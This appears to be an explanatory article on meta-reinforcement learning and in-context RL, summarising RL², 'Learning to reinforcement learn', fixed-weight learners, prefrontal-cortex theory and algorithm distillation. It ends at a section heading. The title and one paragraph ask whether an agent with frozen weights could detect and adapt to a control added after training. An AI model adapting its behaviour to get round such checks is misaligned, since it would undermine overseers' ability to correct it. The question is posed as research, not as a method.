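# Meta-learning and in-context reinforcement learning: how outer training produces inner learners, and whether they could adapt to a new control

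## Background: reinforcement learning and learning at two levels

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a slow training process produces a system that can itself learn new tasks quickly. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies this to learning from trial, error and reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using methods that need a lot of experience to produce methods that need little. In one version, training produces a neural network that improves at an unfamiliar task as it works on it, even though its parameters no longer change. This version is called in-context reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on it.

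The definitions matter more than they used to. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) write in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that large general-purpose models increasingly show behaviour that once required special training schemes, and that without precise terms it is hard to judge how much of that behaviour is meta-learning.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards that follow, without anyone demonstrating the right action. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses the example of a bird looking for food. At any moment the bird is in some state, such as being over a particular field. It takes an action, receives a reward (worms) or nothing, and ends up in a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one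 run of the task from start to end, such as a day's foraging.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's objective is the expected total of its rewards,

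J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. Jensen's test environment is a small grid with a cliff along part of one edge. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, walking off the cliff costs 100, and every other step costs 1. The best policy follows the shortest route that avoids the cliff, and it needs no memory, because the agent's present square contains everything relevant to the next move.

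Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that takes in data from past episodes and returns a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person designs this algorithm, whereas meta-RL learns some or all of it.

### When the best action depends on the past

Many environments hide part of their state. Beck and colleagues describe a robot cook that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in a closed cabinet and the spices on a high shelf. Suppose the robot opens the left cabinet, finds no pots and closes it again. Its camera now shows the same image as a minute earlier, but the best next action has changed, because opening that cabinet again would waste time. A rule based only on the current image cannot account for this change.

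Such cases are formally modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions under these conditions. An optimal policy in a POMDP depends on the history of observations and actions, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in that history. One such summary is a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in.

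Learning a new task has the same structure, and much of the theory of meta-RL rests on this fact. When a task is drawn at random from a known collection and the agent isn't told which one, the hidden state consists of the task's identity, including its rewards and transitions, and the agent's position within it. The agent observes its position, its previous action and the reward that followed. It needs the reward as an input because the reward is evidence about the unknown reward function. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest expected reward given the distribution of tasks and everything observed so far. Such a policy explores, remembers and adjusts, although it is formally a fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

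### Bandits, exploration and regret

The simplest setting for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. It has k arms, and the agent has a fixed number of pulls. Each pull of arm i gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. The bandit does not change between pulls.

Even here the agent faces a conflict between exploring (pulling an arm to find out how good it is) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best). Suppose there are two arms, and each one's probability of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The first arm has given a reward on six of ten pulls, and the second has not been tried. The first arm's estimated probability is 7/12, or about 0.58, and the second arm's is 0.5. With one pull left, the first arm is the right choice. With a hundred left, the second is worth trying. Each pull of it gives up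 about 0.08 of a reward on average, but there is roughly a two-in-five chance that its true probability is above 0.58, in which case the agent can benefit for the rest of the run.

Researchers usually score bandit algorithms by regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. Over T pulls it is

R(T) = Σ [μ(best arm) − μ(arm pulled at step t)], summed from t = 1 to T,

where μ is an arm's average payoff. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, an agent that pulls the worse arm ten times has a regret of 5, however lucky those ten pulls were. A good algorithm's regret grows quickly at first and then levels off.

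Three standard algorithms serve as yardsticks for learned ones:

- UCB1 (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest value of m + c√(2 log t / n), where m is the arm's average payoff so far, n the number of times the agent has pulled it, t the current step and c a constant, so that rarely tried arms get a bonus.
- Thompson sampling draws one possible payoff probability for each arm according to current beliefs and pulls the arm that comes out highest. It is a case of posterior sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis about the task according to its present probability and acting as if it were true.
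- The Gittins index computes a single number for each arm that includes the value of what further pulls might reveal, and pulls the arm with the highest number.

The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal when the pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), one of the two papers that brought recurrent networks of this kind into deep reinforcement learning, states these conditions. The other, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), calls the index optimal for a fixed number of pulls, but the standard theorem covers only the infinite, discounted case. In an experiment of 100 pulls, the index is therefore a very strong benchmark, but a learned algorithm could slightly outperform it.

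### Two places to store what a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and simple non-linear functions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training changes them, typically by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in whatever direction reduces the error or raises the reward. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input, and they change with the input even when the weights stay fixed.

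A recurrent network feeds some of its activations from one step into the next, so traces of earlier inputs can persist. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, does not need this loop because its input window can hold the earlier observations, actions and rewards themselves. "Context" means the record of the past that the network can use, whether in its recurrent state or in its input window.

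A network therefore stores information in two places. In the design of Duan and colleagues, the weights encode a learning algorithm and the activations hold the current state of that algorithm on the task at hand. For a two-armed bandit, the weights might contain a general rule such as "try both arms, then favour the one that gives more reward", while the activations contain "the left arm has given a reward three times out of four", though real networks do not store sentences. Duan and colleagues carry these activations, the network's recurrent state, over from one episode to the next on the same task and clear them when the task changes.

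Moeini and colleagues formally distinguish an ordinary policy, which chooses an action from the current state alone, from an in-context learner, which uses both the state and a context while its weights stay fixed. The observable sign of in-context learning is in-context improvement, where performance rises as the context fills with information about the task. The usual explanation, which Moeini and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm as it processes the context. The improvement is easy to measure, but it is much harder to determine what happens inside the network to produce it.

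### Outer training and the inner learner

Outer training is the slow process that sets the weights, and the inner learner is the trained network that then improves on new tasks with its weights frozen. Many papers speak of an outer loop and an inner loop. In the basic recipe for a network with memory, outer training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution, the set of training tasks with their probabilities.
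2. Clear the network's memory and let it interact with the task for one or more episodes, with its memory running on from each episode to the next.
3. Add up the reward from the whole interaction.
4. Adjust the weights so that this total tends to be higher next time.

Outer training can produce exploration without anyone programming a strategy for it. Because the total covers the whole interaction, an early action that earns nothing but reveals where the reward lies can still raise it, and outer training strengthens the tendency to take such actions. Beck and colleagues define the objective so that it can exclude the first K episodes. If K is 0, mistakes lower the score from the first step. With a larger K, the agent can explore freely before scoring begins, so outer training favours riskier exploration.

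Beck and colleagues point out two drawbacks of training for fast learning. Outer training needs far more data than training on a single task, and it fits the learning algorithm to the training tasks, which can make the algorithm worse on others. In practice, the tasks usually share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards, transitions or starting states.

The original papers use "trial" and "episode" in different ways, which can confuse readers. Duan and colleagues use "trial" for all of an agent's interaction with one task, over one or more episodes. Beck and colleagues do the same, with "lifetime" as an alternative. This usage is more useful because it leaves "episode" free for a single run. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the whole interaction with a task and, in their bandit experiments, "trial" for a single pull of an arm. Learning "within an episode" in their paper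 therefore means what Duan and colleagues would call learning within a trial.

### Learning with fixed weights before 2016

The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights is older than deep learning. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the weight-changing algorithms that train ordinary networks. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without changing its synapses.

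A later paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* by Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), shows how the conversion works for a single connection. The connection has a weight W and a rule that computes its new value from the old value, the input, the output and the error. A small recurrent network replaces the rule and computes the same function, with the value of W circulating in it as a signal. A unit that multiplies the input by this signal replaces the connection itself. The weight is now an activation, and the fixed weights of the enlarged network contain the rule for updating it.

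The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them. In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) presented a way to design such networks and compared the signals circulating in them to short-term memory. Building the networks could be laborious. In *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, Younger and Redd (2010) report that they trained or designed small sub-networks for the parts of a learning algorithm and then joined them by hand. One resulting network, with 33 neurons, could learn any of 14 simple logical functions from feedback in about 15 to 21 steps with its standard settings.

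In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) removed the need for hand design. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very poor one, and that gradient descent could improve it. They trained the network on sequences, each generated by a different mathematical function. At each step, the network received a new input x and the correct answer to the previous step, and had to produce the correct answer for x. The answers were delayed because a network given the current answer could simply copy it to its output. With the previous answer, the network could work out its last error and use that to narrow down which function had generated the sequence. Since every wrong output added to the training error, outer training favoured networks that worked out the function after few examples.

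Of the architectures compared, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory cells, learned to do this. An LSTM with 5,373 weights needed about 35 examples to learn a new quadratic function of two variables with six randomly chosen coefficients, with no change to its weights. The inner learner's speed and accuracy also depended on the length of the training sequences. On a simpler family of functions, training on sequences of 64 examples produced a network that learned in about 10 steps, while training on sequences of 1,000 examples produced one that took about 50 steps but ended up more accurate.

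*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* also examines the memory cells of two networks that both looked like fast learners from their outputs. In the network trained on a set of sixteen logical functions, the cells had come to hold a four-digit binary code, just enough to give each function its own number. The paper notes that this scheme works only for small sets. Such a network picks an entry from a list fixed by outer training, and it would have no entry for a function outside the list. In the network trained on a family of functions with three continuous parameters, the cells held three continuous values, which can at least describe functions that never occurred in training.

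All of this was supervised learning, in which the network receives the right answer, though one step late. In 2016, Duan et al. and Wang et al. each instead gave a recurrent network its previous action and the resulting reward. A reward is weaker evidence than an answer because it shows only how well the chosen action did, not how well the others would have done. The network therefore has to explore other actions as well as remember the results of past ones.

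### Adapting by further gradient steps

Another family of methods keeps changing the weights on each new task. The best-known is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), from 2017. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the first landmark of gradient-based meta-learning and RL² as its counterpart among memory-based methods. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes MAML's inner loop as standard gradient-based learning. Outer training runs this inner loop on some data from a task, measures how well the adapted network does on further data, and changes the starting weights so that the next round of adaptation works better.

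"Inner loop" is thus a broader term than "inner learner". *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a system whose inner loop optimises the parameters of several policies while the outer loop sets their subgoals. Both loops change parameters. Once in use, a MAML-style agent adapts only if someone collects data and runs further training steps, whereas in a network that learns through its context, any adaptation happens while it is acting.

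A control here means a restriction, penalty or check that someone adds to an agent's environment after its training. It can change the rewards or the transitions, making a familiar task a different one. Could an inner learner with frozen weights detect such a change through its context and adjust to it, even though its outer training included nothing similar?

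## Training across tasks by reinforcement learning: RL² and "Learning to reinforcement learn"

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) set out to train a reinforcement-learning algorithm instead of designing one. They treated the whole process of learning a task as a single stretch of behaviour and used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to improve it. The name refers to this use of reinforcement learning on reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues were finishing work on nearly the same method when *RL²* appeared. They preferred tasks that share a pattern, because a learner that has picked up the pattern can be faster than a general-purpose algorithm, whereas Duan and colleagues mostly used randomly generated tasks with little common structure.

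### How RL² trains a learner

RL² follows the basic recipe for outer training, which is to draw a task, run the network on it for a whole trial, and adjust the weights to raise the total reward. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial and is reset for each new task. At every step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Without the flag, a return to the starting state could look like an effect of the last action. The network then updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

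In symbols, the hidden state h develops according to

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁; θ),

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward, d the flag and θ the weights. The probabilities of the next action depend only on hₜ. Outer training looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_{N−1}],

where N is the number of steps in the whole trial and the average runs over tasks drawn from the task distribution as well as over chance events within each task. A reward in the last episode therefore counts towards the value of an action in the first.

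Duan and colleagues used standard parts for everything else. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the outer algorithm was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state after each episode and found no improvement.

The outer training is slow. In the bandit experiments, it ran for up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. If each item in a batch is one step of interaction, as is usual with this kind of algorithm, the network trained on up to 250 million pulls before it was tested on new bandits for 10 to 500 pulls each.

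### Why the sum over a trial produces exploration

This objective favours exploration, as a small numerical example shows. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. In each new task, arm B is equally likely to give 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull.

An agent that stays with A earns 0.6n over n pulls. An agent that tries B first earns 0.5 on average from that pull, and it then knows which arm is better. In half the tasks it goes on to earn 1 per pull from B, and in the other half it returns to A and earns 0.6, which averages 0.8. Its expected total is

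0.5 + 0.8(n − 1).

With one pull, trying B earns less on average than staying with A (0.5 against 0.6). With two pulls, trying B first earns more (1.3 against 1.2), and with ten pulls it earns 7.7 against 6. An agent that always pulled the better arm would earn 0.8n on average over n pulls, so staying with A has a regret of 0.2n, while trying B first has a regret of 0.3 for any n.

Discounting can remove the advantage of exploring. With two pulls and a discount factor γ, trying B first earns 0.5 + 0.8γ, and staying with A earns 0.6 + 0.6γ, so exploring is better only if γ is above 0.5. An outer objective that gives little weight to later rewards therefore produces a learner that explores too little.

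The benefit also depends on what the network does after the first pull. If it tries B and then moves to A regardless of the result, it earns 0.1 less than if it had never tried B. Outer training can get past this problem because an untrained network acts more or less at random, so it sometimes pulls B and receives 1. Another pull of B then earns more than a pull of A, so the updates strengthen the tendency to stay with B after receiving 1. Once the network has that tendency, trying B on the first pull becomes worthwhile, and the updates strengthen that too.

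The network needs both memory and the reward as an input to do this. If it lacks either one, its later choices cannot depend on whether B gave a reward of 1 or 0, so it can do no better than pulling A every time for a reward of 0.6 per pull.

### RL² on bandits

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandits whose arms had payoff probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the trained network with standard algorithms on 1,000 new bandits in each setting. They tuned the standard algorithms separately for each setting and gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution of payoff probabilities, which made these algorithms harder to beat. The table shows the average total reward in seven of the nine settings.

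| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

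With 100 pulls and 10 arms, RL² earned 83.5 and the Gittins index 82.8. The index is not exactly optimal for a fixed number of pulls, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so this result doesn't mean that the network beat an optimal algorithm. They also point out that most published bandit algorithms aim for low regret in the long run, which leaves some room for a method that optimises directly for a small number of pulls.

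At 500 pulls the network fell behind the Gittins strategy, most clearly with 50 arms, where it earned 438.9 against 463.7. That is about 0.88 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the Gittins strategy scores 1. Either the network could not keep track of 50 arms over 500 pulls, or outer training had failed to find the right weights. To test which, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins strategy, so that it was given the right action at every step and did not have to find it by trial and error. The imitating network performed as well as the Gittins strategy. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, and the shortfall came from the outer reinforcement learning.

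The discount factor of 0.99 used in training is a likely contributor. It reduces a reward 100 pulls away to about 37 per cent of its value, which weakens the incentive to search carefully among 50 arms even when 500 pulls are available. The imitation test doesn't measure this effect separately.

### Random decision problems and mazes

In a bandit, an action affects only the reward, so Duan and colleagues next used decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, in which every action also affects the next state. For each problem, they drew the average reward and the transition probabilities of every state and action at random. An episode lasted 10 steps and always began in the same state.

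With 10 episodes per trial, RL² earned a reward of 156.2. The best hand-designed algorithm, which adds a bonus for rarely visited states and actions, earned 150.2, and random actions earned 100.1. RL² also led at 25 episodes (445.7 against 427.8) and slightly at 50. At 100 episodes it fell behind, earning 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best alternative, an optimistic form of posterior sampling.

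The early lead plausibly comes from how short the trials are. Ten episodes give the agent only 100 steps, too few to estimate the average reward and transition probabilities for each of the 50 combinations of state and action. A general-purpose algorithm keeps exploring even when few steps remain to use what it finds, whereas outer training on short trials favours a network that settles early on a good enough policy. Duan and colleagues attribute the later reversal to the outer problem becoming harder to solve as trials get longer.

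In the last test, the agent had to find a target in a maze, receiving a small first-person colour image at each step. It gained 1 point for reaching the target, and lost 0.04 for each step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and the target's position stayed the same for both episodes of a trial, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. Duan and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes, five cells wide, and tested it on 1,000 others.

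In the new small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and the second path was at least as short as the first in 91.7 per cent of mazes. In larger mazes, nine cells wide, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps, and the second path was at least as short as the first in 71.4 per cent. The network found the target more than 95 per cent of the time in both sizes.

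Even in small mazes, the network sometimes found the target in the first episode but searched for it in the second as if it never had. When Duan and colleagues let trials run for five episodes instead of the two used in training, the network kept most of its improvement but did not improve further. Paths in the small mazes took 42.6 steps in the third episode and 43.9 in the fifth. The results come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with a run's initial random weights.

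### Learning what the training tasks have in common

Wang and colleagues began with a similar bandit test. They trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than that of the Gittins index. These results come from the five best of 100 combinations of training settings, so they don't represent a typical run. Jensen later reproduced the basic result and published the code. In Jensen's version, the activations start from the same point in every trial and move to different regions depending on the arms' payoff probabilities, and the network takes longer to settle on an arm when the two probabilities are close.

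In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and kept the others. Performance fell to chance on all the bandit tasks, which confirmed that the reward input is essential.

"Learning to reinforcement learn" then linked the two arms so that their payoff probabilities always added up to 1. A pull of either arm then gives information about both, because a failure on the left is evidence for the right. Standard algorithms treat the arms as separate and ignore this evidence. Networks trained on linked arms used it, and on linked bandits they did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. On bandits with independent arms, they did worse than the network trained on independent arms.

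For example, suppose the left arm gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the right arm 90 per cent. When arms are linked, repeated rewards on the left are good evidence that the right arm is poor, so a network trained on linked arms will stay on the left. That assumption reduced the exploration it needed during training, but here it keeps the network from finding the better arm.

### Paying for information

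With linked arms, the agent can learn everything it needs while always pulling the arm that looks best. Wang and colleagues designed another bandit in which the agent has to give up reward to gain information. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. Of the first ten arms, the target pays 5 and the others pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and ten times its payoff is the number of the target. For example, a payoff of 0.2 means the target is arm 2.

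The eleventh arm has the lowest average reward on the first pull, 0.55 against 1.4 for each of the others, but pulling it first earns the most over the whole trial. An agent that pulls it once and then pulls the target four times earns 20.55 on average, while an agent that tries the first ten arms one by one until it finds the target earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the target.

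Thompson sampling did not pull the eleventh arm, even when it had the true distribution of tasks, because it pulls only arms that would be best in some possible arrangement of payoffs, and the eleventh arm never is. Outer training can therefore produce a form of exploration that a standard algorithm lacks. However, the eleventh arm had the same role in every training task, and the network had to find only the target's position during a trial, so the result does not show that the network can recognise a useful source of information in an unfamiliar task.

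### Payoffs that change during a trial

In all these bandits, the payoffs stay fixed until the trial ends, so outer training does not reward a network for checking whether a previously good arm is still good. In their "restless" bandits, Wang and colleagues let the payoff probabilities change during the 100 pulls, slowly in some trials and quickly in others. The agent received no signal indicating which kind of trial it was in.

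When payoffs change quickly, recent results should count for more. A common way to express this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule from psychology,

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the estimated value of an option, r the latest reward and α the learning rate. If α is 0.5, the latest result makes up half of the new estimate. If it is 0.05, the estimate changes slowly and reflects a long history.

The trained network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best single learning rate α. Wang and colleagues then fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the network's choices to find the learning rate that best described them. The fitted rate was higher in trials with fast changes, so the network's behaviour adjusted to the speed of change although its weights did not change. The fit was imperfect, and they conclude that the network does not follow the rule exactly.

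Of Wang and colleagues' experiments, this one most closely resembles a change in an agent's surroundings after it has started work. But payoffs also changed during the training tasks, so outer training could have prepared the network for such changes.

### Tasks with several steps

The two-step task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner strengthens actions that led to reward. A model-based learner also uses knowledge of where each action leads. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the first action leads to state X three times out of four and to state Y otherwise, and the second action has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and which state has the higher chance varies between trials.

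A reward after an unusual transition distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent takes the second action, ends up in X through an unusual transition, and receives a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat the second action, while a model-based learner will switch to the first because it leads to X more reliably. The trained network switched, even though the outer algorithm that set its weights was model-free.

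Wang and colleagues caution that a model-free learner can show the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspect that their network does this. The odds of reaching X and Y were also the same in every training task, so the network could have encoded them in its weights without having to infer the consequences of an action.

Another experiment adapts a study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. He kept each pair for several choices and then replaced it with a new pair. After much practice, the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object hid the food. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen, and the agent chose one by turning its view towards it. At test, all photographs were new to the network. Its first choice with each pair was a guess, but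 from the second choice on, a successful network always picked the rewarded photograph, wherever it appeared on the screen.

Even with the best training settings that the search found, only 43 per cent of runs with two LSTM layers reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26 per cent of runs with one layer.

Wang and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier navigation experiment in which the maze stays the same but the goal moves from trial to trial. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time in a trial and about 30 on later visits in the same trial. An agent that saw only the current image showed no such improvement.

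### Training on one difficulty and testing on another

Wang and colleagues also made four versions of the linked-arm task, trained networks on each, and tested them on all the others. The two payoff probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium version, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard version. In the fourth version, one arm's probability could be any value between 0 and 1, and the two probabilities summed to 1.

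Networks trained on the easy or medium version did well on the version with arbitrary values. On the hard version, they did as well as the network trained on it, or marginally better. The network trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard version may be difficult to learn from.

The successful transfer seems less surprising given the best strategy for linked arms. A reward on the left arm and a failure on the right each count as one vote for the left arm, and vice versa. Because both arms are equally informative, there is no reason to explore, and the best strategy is to pull whichever arm has more votes. This strategy is the same in all four versions, which differ only in how strong the evidence from each vote is. To be at least 90 per cent sure of the better arm, an agent needs a lead of one vote in the easy version,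 two in the medium version and six in the hard version.

So a network that has learned the rule on easy bandits already has the right rule for hard ones. This generalisation is useful because the network has to keep counting for much longer on hard bandits. But the test tasks needed the same rule as the training tasks. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms, which needed a different rule.

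### The prefrontal cortex and three conditions

Some members of the same group then proposed, in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), that the brain works in a similar way. In the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine signals the difference between expected and received reward, and this signal changes the strength of connections between neurons. Yet the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also seems to learn from reward. Its neurons track recent actions, recent rewards and the current value of each option through their moment-to-moment activity. The theory starts from the question of why the brain would have two such systems.

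The answer that Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose is that one system trains the other. Dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal network, and the activity of that network comes to carry out a faster learning algorithm of its own. They argue that this happens when three conditions hold together:

- **Memory.** The network is recurrent, and its inputs include the latest action and reward along with what the agent perceives.
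- **Weights trained by reinforcement learning.** A reward-driven algorithm adjusts the connections over a long period.
- **A series of related tasks.** The agent faces tasks that differ from one another but share some structure.

In the 2016 experiments, networks without the reward input performed at chance and the navigation agent without memory did not improve, which shows why the first condition matters. The third matters because, as Duan and colleagues argue, an agent facing tasks that require different strategies has to use its past experience in the trial to work out which strategy fits. If there were only one task, the weights could store its solution, and a network would gain nothing by learning during the trial.

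Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe the three conditions as sufficient. In practice, the conditions make an inner learner possible but don't guarantee that a given training run will produce one. In the paper's version of Harlow's task, all 50 networks met the conditions, but only 14 reached the highest possible performance.

The paper tests the theory in six simulations of published experiments on animals and humans, with the network's weights frozen in every test. One simulation uses a bandit that alternates between stable and changeable periods. Human participants learn faster in the changeable periods, and so did the network. The outer algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, and the rates that described the network's behaviour were several orders of magnitude larger. About 37 per cent of the network's units tracked how changeable the task currently was.

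Another simulation used two targets, only one of which gave a reward, and the rewarded target occasionally switched. When a monkey discovers that one target has changed, its dopamine response to the other target changes too, before it has tried that target again. The simulated dopamine signal showed the same effect. Again, the network had trained on a task in which these reversals were a regular feature.

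The paper also returns to the two-step task, with payoffs that change during the trial. It examines how each choice depends on the previous five, which can rule out the kind of model-free explanation that Wang and colleagues had suspected. The network's choices again matched the model-based pattern, and its internal reward-prediction errors correlated strongly with those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and not at all with those of a model-free one. This strengthens the case that the network uses the task's structure, though it had encountered that structure throughout training.

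*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested in mice whether slow learning across sessions depends on changes in connections, while fast learning from choice to choice depends on activity. The mice chose between two water spouts whose reward probabilities switched every 60 to 80 choices, and over many sessions they became better at following the switches. The researchers then used light to block a molecular process that strengthens connections in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Mice treated this way throughout 30 training sessions improved more slowly than untreated ones. In expert mice, the same treatment did not disrupt the adjustment from one choice to the next, but switching off the area's activity did. These results match the theory's predictions, but the treatment blocks only one route by which connections change, so other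 routes may still contribute to the fast learning.

Recent recordings from rats offer similar evidence. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed four rats as they learned that a feeding site runs low while they stay there and recovers when they leave. At first the rats chose sites based on recent rewards. Later they often returned to the best site after a short visit elsewhere, even if the other site had just rewarded them. By then, the pattern of prefrontal activity shifted while a rat was still travelling to a new site, before it could receive a reward there. The rats took many sessions to learn the new rule. In the theory's terms, they adapted to it through slow training, and only afterwards could fast learning use it.

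### How RL² has fared since

RL² became the usual point of comparison for later methods, and its record is mixed. Hoppmann and Scholz compare published learning curves from several studies and report poor final performance on simulated walking and running tasks and on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. RL² typically improves a little at first and then hardly at all. MAML, which adapts by further gradient steps, reached almost 100 per cent success on some of the robot-arm tasks.

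The ranking differs on a running task outside the range of the training tasks. There RL² scored around −150 almost from the start, while MAML never did better than −400. Hoppmann and Scholz suspect that RL²'s fast adaptation explains this, but say the published curves are not enough to confirm it. They also note that RL² performs better when its outer training uses a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead of TRPO. This agrees with the imitation test on 50-armed bandits, where the same network did better when it no longer had to discover a good strategy through reinforcement learning.

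## Training on recorded learning: algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers

Imitation helped Duan and colleagues' network on 50-armed bandits, and outer training can also consist entirely of imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded ordinary reinforcement-learning agents as they learned and trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action. The transformer does not act in any environment during this training, but afterwards it can learn a new task by trial and error with its weights frozen.

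### Predicting what a learning agent does next

Algorithm distillation has four steps:

1. Draw many tasks and train a separate agent from scratch on each one, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm (the source algorithm).
2. Save everything each agent observed, did and received, in order, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. This record is the agent's learning history.
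3. Cut stretches of several episodes out of the histories and train a transformer to predict each action from everything that precedes it in the stretch.
4. Freeze the weights, start with an empty context and let the transformer act on a new task. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest ones drop out once the window is full.

The loss in the third step is

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

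where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps of each history, aₜ is the action the source agent took, hₜ₋₁ the history up to the previous step and oₜ the current observation. Whatever the agent did counts as the right answer, including its mistakes, and no term in the loss asks for more reward.

Training nevertheless pushes the transformer to learn about improvement, because the agents in the records improve. Suppose a source agent pulled the left arm of a bandit on 65 per cent of the pulls in the context, and has now learned enough to pull it 80 per cent of the time. A model that repeats the average of its context predicts 0.65, and its expected loss on the next pull is 0.55. A model that infers how much the agent has improved predicts 0.8, and its expected loss is 0.50. Accurate prediction therefore means predicting a somewhat better policy than the one shown in the context.

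When the transformer acts, its predicted actions and their results become part of the context for later predictions. With an empty context, it wanders like an agent at the start of training. Once a reward appears in the context, a learning agent's most likely next move is one that makes the reward a little more frequent. The transformer makes that move, and its next prediction is then based on a context that contains slightly better behaviour.

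Earlier transformers had imitated agents, but they did not improve by trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suggest that either the training data came from fully trained experts and so contained no learning, or the context was too short to show any. The Decision Transformer, for example, used contexts of 10 to 17 steps on Atari games that can last for thousands of steps. An agent hardly changes in so few steps, so the best prediction is that it will keep behaving the same way.

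### Dark rooms and a water maze

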